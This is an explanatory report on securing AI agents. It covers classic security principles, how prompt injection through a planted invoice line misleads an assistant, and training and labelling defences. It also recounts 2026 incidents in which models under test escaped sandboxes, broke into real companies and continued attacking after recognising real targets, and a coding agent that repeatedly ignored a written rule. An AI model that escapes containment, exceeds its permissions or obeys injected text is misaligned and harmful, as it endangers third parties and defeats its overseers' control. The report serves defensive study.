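# Securing AI agents: conventional security, containment and control

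## What today's security assumes, and where AI agents differ

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read data and act on other systems. While a chatbot returns text to its user, an agent may search that user's mail, run commands on a computer, fill in a form on a website or send a message, and it may do several of these in a row without further prompting. Securing agents means preventing them from disclosing, altering or destroying things against the wishes of the people they work for, whether the cause is an outside attacker, an error or the model's own behaviour. Organisations protect their computers with methods developed over about five decades for a different kind of program, one whose code fixes in advance what it can do.

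### The standard arrangement

Computers have long had to run untrusted programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual way of doing so safely. The program runs on one side of a security boundary and must request anything it needs from the other side, such as a file or a network connection. A component called the reference monitor intercepts each request, checks it against a stated policy, and allows or refuses it. The idea of a reference monitor developed in work for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, the period of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Under the original conditions, the monitor must run on every request, resist tampering, and be simple enough for someone to verify.

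The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the monitor, the policy and everything else that must work correctly for the arrangement to hold, such as the operating system and hardware. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. "Trusted" means that security depends on these components, even though they may be unreliable. A flaw in any of them can undermine the protection the others provide, so designers try to keep the base small.

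Two rules govern how the monitor and its policy should work. Saltzer and Schroeder gave both their classic wording in a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up and maintenance. It therefore needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, a requirement that matters a good deal for agents. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, so identifying the user is not enough to rule out misuse.

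Access rules don't control what a program does with data it is allowed to see. Suppose a customer gives confidential data to a service program that needs it. Even if the customer denies the service access to everything else, the service can still pass that data to the service's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) named this difficulty and observed that the customer generally sees no sign of such a leak. The data may escape through storage that the service can write and an outsider can read, or through a legitimate output such as the bill, in which the service can encode a few bits. It may also escape through a covert channel, which is something never intended to carry information, such as the service's load on the machine. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would stop leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He proposed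 a workable rule that a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are themselves confined, and he accepted that some customers would settle for a cap on the rate of leakage.

Sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code, follow the same idea. So does information-flow control, in which the system labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. Saltzer and Schroeder already cited one such system, ADEPT, which tracked the classification of everything used to create a file and gave the file the highest classification among them.

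A program can also cause harm without being malicious or, in the ordinary sense, broken. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

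Every check in the story worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who licensed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Hardy added that the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when the operators, for a sensible reason, added the licence. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would write to the file using only that ticket.

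### The conventional security stack

Organisations apply these principles through layers of products and routines, known together as the conventional security stack. Network filtering compares traffic with rules about addresses and protocols, and blocks content that matches known threats. Identity and access management establishes who is making a request, then looks up what that person or program may do, often by job role. Endpoint protection software on laptops and servers monitors running programs and files for signs of compromise. Data-loss prevention scans outgoing material for sensitive content, typically by matching keywords or the format of identifiers such as card numbers. Logging records who did what and when. Patching replaces software that has known flaws.

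For a long time, network security relied mainly on defending the perimeter. Anyone who got past the firewall and logged in, including an intruder, could reach a broad collection of internal systems. Zero trust is a response to that weakness. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST guide to the subject, defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while treating the network as already compromised. The guide compares perimeter security to an airport where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mingle freely in the departure area. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoints as close as possible to each gate. A policy decision point decides on a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. The decision can draw on the user's identity, the device's software versions,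 the time and place of the request, and how the account has behaved before.

Zero trust is a reference monitor spread across a company's network and supplied with better information. It should keep a compromised account away from resources outside its normal purview, but Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to read the employee database. The check establishes that the account is allowed to read the data, but not the reason for a particular request.

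### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The paper studies agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines and connect to their files, mail and calendars. Most agents have some version of the parts it describes.

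An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model has no direct contact with the world. Its context window holds the text it can process at one time: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has read. Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for example to search the web or run a command. Memory carries preferences and facts from one session to the next. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let the tools log in to the user's accounts. Ordinary software called the runtime connects these parts.

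Suppose a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime sends the model the request along with the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant memory, such as the user's location. The model outputs a call to a weather tool. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which then outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a step limit.

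Pirch and colleagues map this design onto an operating system. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core that controls access. Tools correspond to the calls programs use to request services from the kernel, and the model corresponds to an untrusted user. Under this mapping, the standard arrangement fits well enough, but the four agents they tested did not follow it. All four placed trusted and untrusted material in one shared context and enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so no real boundary separated enforcement from input processing. Many agents also carry security guidance in the text files that shape the model's behaviour. This guidance depends entirely on how the model interprets it, and later text in the context can override it.

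*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an organisation relies on a model to refuse bad requests, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base, even though its behaviour is probabilistic. A monitor that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time is of limited use against an attacker who can keep trying until one gets through.

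### Where the old assumptions fail

Conventional computer systems can enforce a separation between instructions and data. A processor can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there can run as code. A database can fix the form of a command before the user's input arrives, so the input cannot alter it. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Labels can mark which part is which, but nothing enforces them as the processor enforces its memory marks, and models do confuse instructions with data. Prompt injection exploits this confusion by placing text in material that an agent reads, written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A system's semantic attack surface is the set of inputs that can mislead it through their meaning,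 even when their format is valid. For an agent that reads mail and browses the web, that surface includes anything a stranger can send to it or publish online.

A rule against following any instructions found in data would block much useful work. An agent learns how to use a tool, for example, by reading the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an entry on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds a note saying that the entry depends on another, and a good assistant would read both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts that pages load from elsewhere, and they handle it by tracking the address each script came from and restricting what it can access. Agents generally lack a dependable version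 of either safeguard.

The classic intruder starts outside and has to break in, whereas an AI agent starts inside with delegated authority, meaning access that a user or organisation has granted it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that handles system failures at two in the morning (CoSAI, 2026). Such an agent is useless if it cannot read logs and open communication channels, but anyone who can get text into those logs may be able to use its access for other purposes. Rose and colleagues described a similar risk in 2020, warning that an attacker might induce a software agent to perform a task that the attacker had no privilege to perform.

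Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, but an outsider could influence it only through the name of an output file. Any text an agent reads can influence it, and its authority may extend to all of a person's work. The problem grows when agents work together. CoSAI describes a less privileged agent asking a more privileged one, in plain English, to act on its behalf. Unless the second agent is built to refuse, the request bypasses the access controls. Giving agents their own identities and narrower, shorter-lived permissions addresses part of this, but someone has to know what the agent will need.

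It is hard to know which permissions an agent needs, because its tasks are not fixed in advance. A phone app normally has one purpose. Its developer chooses from a list of permissions, the user approves them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent's task instead comes from a request in ordinary language, which may change a minute later, so there is no equivalent code to check. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on GitLab entry 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open that entry and write in its comment box, and it can't be set until the user has typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the entry, the policy has to change while the context already holds text from strangers. Wiping the context first would be safe, but it would also discard what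 the agent had learned.

It is also unclear where to place the check. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot express "may comment but may not delete". A rule about purposes can, but enforcing it requires judging the purpose of a request written in ordinary language, and CoSAI says no reliable method for doing that exists.

The old principles are still relevant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents, each involving an information flow that a sound policy would have barred. In one, material from an untrusted document or website entered ChatGPT's long-term memory, which should have held only the user's own preferences, and the user's later conversations then went to an outsider's server. Lampson insisted that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, but an agent's memory is meant to carry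 information from one conversation to the next.

### Target, instrument, actor

Discussions of AI and security often conflate situations that call for different defences. In one, the AI system is the target, and an outside attacker manipulates the agent, usually through prompt injection. In another, an attacker uses an AI system to write fraudulent messages or search for flaws in software. The victim need not run any agents, and the attack arrives through the same networks and accounts as one carried out by hand. Conventional security is therefore the relevant defence, though it may face more attacks and faster ones.

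The AI system may also act on its own, taking prohibited actions that no outsider asked for. The leading example is the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI's agents were undergoing internal evaluations with reduced safeguards in the models when they used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation and compromised systems at both companies.

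An agent that has been manipulated and one that misbehaves on its own can send exactly the same request across a security boundary, and a monitor can refuse it without identifying which kind of agent sent it. The paper therefore calls for policies that hold whatever the cause of a prohibited action. The cause matters more for defenses away from the boundary. Screening incoming text does not stop an agent that misbehaves without being deceived, and a model with no tendency to misbehave may still be easy to fool.

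### An invoice with a request in it

An employee in purchasing might use an assistant that can read their mail, fetch web pages and send messages, and ask it to handle supplier invoices as they arrive. One invoice contains an extra line asking for a certain contract to be forwarded to an address outside the company. The company has a full set of conventional security tools but has added nothing designed for agents. When the assistant opens the invoice, the invoice's text joins the user's instructions in the context window. A well-trained model may ignore the extra line, but in this example the model treats it as part of the job, finds the contract in the user's mail and calls the tool that sends messages.

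Network filtering could block the invoice when it arrives or the assistant's message when it leaves, but neither looks suspicious. The invoice is a valid document from a mail server with no bad reputation, and it contains no malicious code, because scanners don't treat an English sentence as code. The message travels over an encrypted connection to the company's own mail service, like every other message the assistant has sent that day.

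Identity and access management checks the credential attached to each request. The assistant's credential is genuine, and the user granted it access to read and send mail because the assistant needs both to do its work. The access policy has entries for accounts and resources, but not for where the instruction to send a message came from.

A zero trust system repeats that check for every request and also checks the state of the device and the time and place of the connection. The results are all normal. Comparing the request with past behaviour is more likely to catch the message, since the assistant has never written to this address before. Rose and colleagues expect a system that takes account of context to catch unusual patterns of access. But people in purchasing write to new addresses all the time, and a rule strict enough to stop this message would also stop many legitimate ones.

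Endpoint protection records an approved program making its usual connections. CoSAI points out that these products log operating-system events and have no access to the instructions an AI model has just received. If the assistant runs on a supplier's servers, there may be no trace of the activity on the user's laptop.

Data-loss prevention is the layer most likely to stop the contract from leaving. The product may hold the message for review if the whole document is attached and either has a confidentiality label or contains a phrase on the company's list. The message will probably pass if nobody labelled the document, or if the rules let purchasing staff send contracts to outside parties, as they must do regularly. It may also pass if the assistant sends a summary in new wording. CoSAI believes no existing product can reliably detect leakage by paraphrase or inference.

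The log will accurately record that the assistant, acting for this user, opened an invoice, opened a contract and sent a message, all of which were permitted. If the log also preserved the text the assistant had read, an investigator could later reconstruct the cause, but the contract will already have leaked. Patching would not help, because every program involved worked as specified.

No layer had the information that the instruction came from the sender of the invoice and not from the user. The assistant had a right to the contract that the sender lacked, which is the same problem as Hardy's billing file. It is also a failure of the condition that Saltzer and Schroeder attached to complete mediation, because the system correctly identified the assistant as the source of each request but did not identify the sender whose instruction the assistant was following.

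People who work on the problem disagree about how to fix it. Some think established security is enough if organisations actually apply it, and that an assistant with this much standing access to contracts and outside addresses was badly configured from the start. Others want to use training and filters (model-level defences) to make the model recognise and ignore the line in the invoice, even under adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. A third group treats the model as untrusted however it was trained, and relies on system-level defences, which are ordinary software or hardware outside the model, to keep the contract from reaching an address the user never chose. A fourth group is concerned chiefly with capable models that may act against their operators unprompted. They would treat these models as possible insiders and subject them to containment (limits,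 enforced from outside, on what they can reach or change) and to control, which adds supervision designed to keep a system safe even if the model works against it. They would also hold some models back from release.

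## The view that established security is enough if it is applied

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had reached computers outside their test environments. Many computer security professionals concluded that the companies had made ordinary mistakes and needed to apply existing security methods. Headlines, by contrast, described agents going rogue.

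In Axios' early August article *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security blamed the incidents on "preventable security mistakes" and dismissed the idea of an AI rebellion. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, another security company, argued that when a safety test depends entirely on its environment, the weak point is the environment, not the model. Robert Costello of Merlin Group accepted that every company makes errors but expected the makers of the most powerful systems to design for those errors.

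Practitioners at that month's Black Hat security conference said much the same in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. Snehal Antani, who runs Horizon3.ai, recalled that in 2019 a prototype agent got past a misconfigured firewall on a founder's home network and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin described an agent that tried to leave its virtual machine during a basic exercise. Both were surprised that the AI companies were only now encountering the problem.

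The trade publication CSO Online put this view most bluntly in October, under a headline saying that AI agents "aren't going rogue". *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, relays its interviews. According to the post, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on a badly configured containment system, not on unusually clever agents. Dan Wallach of RAND, a US research institute, pointed out that the break-in went on for days before anyone noticed. The interviewees said AI companies neglect established security because they treat security as a branch of AI safety, in which they consider themselves the experts, and so turn away people who have built sandboxes for decades.

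Most of these speakers sell security products or services, so they benefit from the claim that the basics are being neglected. But the AI companies' own disclosures support much of that claim.

### The argument step by step

Proponents of this view argue that an agent acts only through network connections, credentials and software, all of which the conventional security stack already governs. In the 2026 incidents, people left connections open and credentials exposed, and did not watch the logs. On this view, the remedy is to configure the existing controls correctly, and no new discipline is needed.

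The claim about how agents act follows almost directly from how they are built. An agent can also act through people, for instance by persuading someone to approve a change, but it still has to send its messages over a connection that somebody could have closed.

"Governing" a connection can mean blocking all outside traffic or choosing which traffic to allow. A firewall can block all of it, whatever the agent's reasons for trying to connect. Choosing what to allow is harder, because it requires some knowledge of what the agent should be doing. The argument that established security is enough is strongest where the agent should have no outside access, as in the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

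### One open connection

All of those incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several AI developers, built the exercises. They were supposed to run without internet access, and Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had none, but an error in the environment left the internet reachable.

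Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed environment and reached Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents within two days. It found a fourth in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and published it on 9 September. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

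Google's case became public on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted the company. In a statement that TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reproduces, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model took the sites it entered for part of the test. The two companies' accounts give this record:

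| Model | When | What it reached | When the developer learned of it | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Third-party systems | August | No; it broke in after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | April 2026 or later | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | 24 July | No, although its reasoning recognised a real company |
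| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 15 systems that ran its harmful software package, then a security company's database | 24 July | No |
| Internal Anthropic research model | April 2026 or later | One company's application | 24 July | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Protected systems at three companies | Late July | Yes, in all three cases, according to Google |

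Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. A spokesman told Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and Irregular confirmed that this was the fault Anthropic had already reported. OpenAI had described another Irregular exercise the day before, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a software engineer's tally on techtrenches.dev, attributes the breaches of four companies to Anthropic's models, three to Google's and one each to Meta's and OpenAI's. The engineer argues that a single supplier's error came to light on four different days, although the disclosures look like an accelerating series of escapes when read in order of publication.

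The details of the incidents further support the practitioners' case. Once on the internet, the models got in through weak passwords, unprotected services and login details that their owners had left in public. Anthropic reports that its models found no complex vulnerabilities in the three original incidents. Exposed login details were plentiful. The engineer cites a count by the company GitGuardian of 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public code during 2025. Detection was also poor, as neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident, not yet known when they wrote, had gone undetected for about seven months.

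Anthropic's repairs are also nearly all conventional security measures, apart from some advice on wording prompts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's interface, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation, monitor runs live and end any that goes out of scope.

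### What the open connection does not explain

The same environment error led to different behaviour in different models, so the configuration alone does not explain what happened. According to Google, Gemini withdrew each time it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised a real company but carried on, sometimes reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In September, it withdrew that judgement and named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

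The evidence came partly from reruns, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued attacking in most of its reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

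Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a related simulation of the package incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would attack real systems. The gap between the models is better evidence than either percentage, and it indicates that training affects what models do when a boundary fails.

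None of this refutes the claim that isolation would have been sufficient. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the lack of isolation was not necessarily the only cause, and the practitioners who say that the models contributed nothing go beyond the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in fits their account even less well, because the models there got out through a previously unknown flaw, for which no patch existed.

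Costello's remark about designing for human error also counts against the simple form of the argument. A specialist supplier and four well-funded AI companies all missed the same open connection for weeks or months. If organisations like these cannot keep their settings right, a defence that depends on correct settings needs a backup. This could be more firewalls and better monitoring, or a model that stops when it detects that it is somewhere it should not be.

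### Weights, keys and packages

The case for relying on established security is stronger for some of the things around an agent. The most valuable of these are the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the weights are stored as very large files that few people or programs need to read and almost none need to send anywhere, and a rule against copying them can be applied without interpreting language.

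The best-known scheme for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

- Security Level 1 withstands amateurs.
- Security Level 2 withstands most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- Security Level 3 withstands criminal syndicates and insiders.
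- Security Level 4 withstands most standard operations by the leading cyber institutions, such as state intelligence services.
- Security Level 5 withstands most of the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

The highest security levels are much harder to reach, because the attacker may have a state's money and years to work, but much of the advice for reaching them is conventional. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces through which software uses the weights, and running a programme against insider threats.

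Anthropic says it began work of this kind in April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. These controls would limit both a thief and one of the company's own models trying to send data out.

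Protecting the weights does not by itself control who uses the model. That same month, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model on restricted release, through a supplier's environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes a failure of access control, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights. RAND's levels also do not cover what a running agent may do, so a company could protect its weights at Level 5 and still connect the model to a mailbox full of contracts.

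Established security also works well for cloud keys, the credentials that let programs use rented computers and storage. An owner can keep them out of an agent's environment, restrict each one to a single service and replace it often, so that a leaked copy soon stops working. The published credentials that Gemini used to enter the companies' systems would have been useless if the companies had cancelled them.

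Software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries, have their own established checks. A company can approve particular versions in advance and refuse the rest. In the Mythos 5 incident, the public registry's automatic defences removed the harmful package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install.

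### Access that the agent was meant to have

The hardest case for this view is an agent that breaks no boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported such a case in August 2026. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) says that AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to win a maintainer's approval. The internet connection was deliberate and the environment worked as its builders intended, but the agents had the means to do more than anyone had authorised.

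People who hold this view reply that organisations have always faced this problem with their own staff. An employee can misuse a valid login, and companies limit the damage with narrow roles, access reviews and logs. Peña and Antani would treat agents as insider threats, restricting their permissions and recording everything they do on a network. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio calls an agent a familiar case of a new identity with broad credentials and no role. He proposes a short allow-list of the systems and data the agent may use and the actions it may take, enforced by software outside the agent.

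The engineer behind the techtrenches.dev tally had a coding agent that published changes to a shared code repository without asking. He wrote a rule telling it never to do so without explicit instruction, but it later did it again. He concluded that the fault was his, because he had given the agent the right to publish and relied on a written rule to keep it from using that right. Removing the right would have made the rule unnecessary.

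Few organisations seem to have seriously tried this remedy. Help Net Security reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* cites an IBM finding that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. This finding is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't include the rate for organisations that had no breach. Still, breaches at organisations that never applied least privilege don't show that it fails.

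The reply works best when someone can specify the task in advance. The Irregular exercises needed no internet access, so the correct permission was obvious. AISI's agents had been given internet access on purpose, and to write a list of allowed sites, the testers would have had to predict which ones a good solution might use. Nandakumara admits that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says companies put off the restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes."

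Some existing controls also rest on assumptions about people. A limit on login attempts works partly because a human intruder gets bored or decides the effort isn't worth it, and AI Central points out that an agent has no such reason to give up. In TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an executive at the security company Mimecast describes agents as ordinary insider risk at higher speed, and thinks identity reviews and checks for unusual behaviour carry over well. But he concedes that data-loss prevention was built around a human moving a file, and that access controls don't show what an agent does within its permissions.

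A defender of the view can always answer that if an agent misused its access, that access must have been too broad. Used this way, the claim can never be wrong, but it doesn't help an administrator set permissions before the agent starts work. A reasonable rule for the purchasing assistant that received the doctored invoice would let it send contracts only to suppliers on file. This would stop the message to an unknown address, though it would cause some delay whenever the company took on a new supplier. A dishonest supplier already on file could still ask for a competitor's contract in the text of an invoice and receive it.

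## The view that the model must be made to resist attack

The assistant's model interprets the request in an invoice, whereas a rule about addresses ignores it. The case for model-level defence starts with this difference, because distinguishing a request for payment from a request for a competitor's contract requires interpreting what the text means.

Fixed rules also cannot cover every legitimate request. For example, a supplier may use an invoice to ask the buyer to quote an order number or return a signed copy of the supplier's contract. A model can instead compare each request with what the user seems to want.

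*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* opposes this view but calls it dominant among researchers. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, found that defences centred on the language model are well established, while work on interactions between agents is still exploratory. Security companies sell products based on a version of the same idea. Cisco claims that its "semantic inspection" assesses the intent and context of every agent action and can block prompt injection without relying on known patterns, but its announcement gives no detection or error rates.

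### Ranking instructions by authority

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. Their paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. OpenAI now ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally the text that tools return.

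Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule exactly in *IH-Challenge*. Let B be the set of allowed responses, which starts as every possible response. For each role, from highest-ranked to lowest, let C be the set of responses that the role's instructions permit. If B and C overlap, the overlap becomes the new B. If they don't, B stays the same and the model ignores the conflicting instruction. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model refuses the user. If the conflicting instruction came from a web page, the model should ignore it and carry on with the task.

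The rule only settles conflicts, and on a literal reading the extra line in the invoice conflicts with nothing, because neither the company nor the user told the assistant to keep contracts inside the company. The model has to infer that someone who asks it to handle invoices would not want it to follow that line. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a blog post on the 2024 paper, Willison explains that the paper's method trained models to make this inference, following lower-ranked instructions that serve the higher-ranked goals and ignoring those that do not.

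Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on easy tasks such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that failures would come from conflicting messages and not from the difficulty of the tasks. For each task, an attacking model with its safeguards removed wrote a message that conflicted with it, tried the message on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times. A short program marked the answers, and training reinforced the ones that passed.

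A model could pass many such tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusal as failure. Without these, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

Training on the full set of tasks raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. These testers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. However, the tasks were simple ones like the PIN, and few real agents have jobs that are so easy to grade. The training also lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

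Four ranks may also be too few for an agent, which can read configuration files, skill descriptions and messages from other agents in a single task. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction a numerical privilege and having the model follow the one with the higher number when two conflict. Current models do not follow this rule reliably, and their behaviour changes with the exact numbers even when the order stays the same.

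### Marking untrusted text

A ranking is useful only if the model can identify the rank of each piece of text, so the runtime labels the text before the model processes it. One method puts different markers in front of instructions and data. Another adds a learned signal to the numerical representation of every token, which labels the whole passage. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding the signal to the representations inside the model and compares this with both methods. Microsoft uses a related technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

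Marking text gives the model information but does not by itself make the model refuse anything. Training determines how much weight the model gives that information. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn some of this weighting even from ordinary training data, in which the replies nearly always obey the system message. This learned trust makes correct labelling a security requirement, because text wrongly given a privileged label gains influence over the model. Researchers have already made models treat tool output as more privileged than it was.

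Simple reminders seem to help less as training improves. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the important instruction after the untrusted text helped the original GPT-5-Mini. For the trained model, this and similar additions brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability, and some reduced both.

### Training against attacks

Developers also train models directly on attacks. OpenAI automates this with GPT-Red, an internal model trained to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in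 training every release since GPT-5.3. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no increase in needless refusals.

That figure measures resistance to the attacker that OpenAI used in training, and to direct injections, which arrive in the conversation. An agent is more exposed to indirect injections, which arrive in the material it fetches. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI's October figures of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection for a later model. At 97.13%, about one indirect test attack in 35 succeeds.

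A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Its 1,130 attacks are designed to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic is comparing its own model with a competitor's, but the success rate rose with repeated attempts for both.

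Training on more attacks can make agents easier to hijack if the attacks repeat one another, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). Guo and colleagues had tried to avoid such repetition by telling their attacking model to explore several strategies.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. This is a fair reading of the developers' figures.

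### Screening what goes in and out

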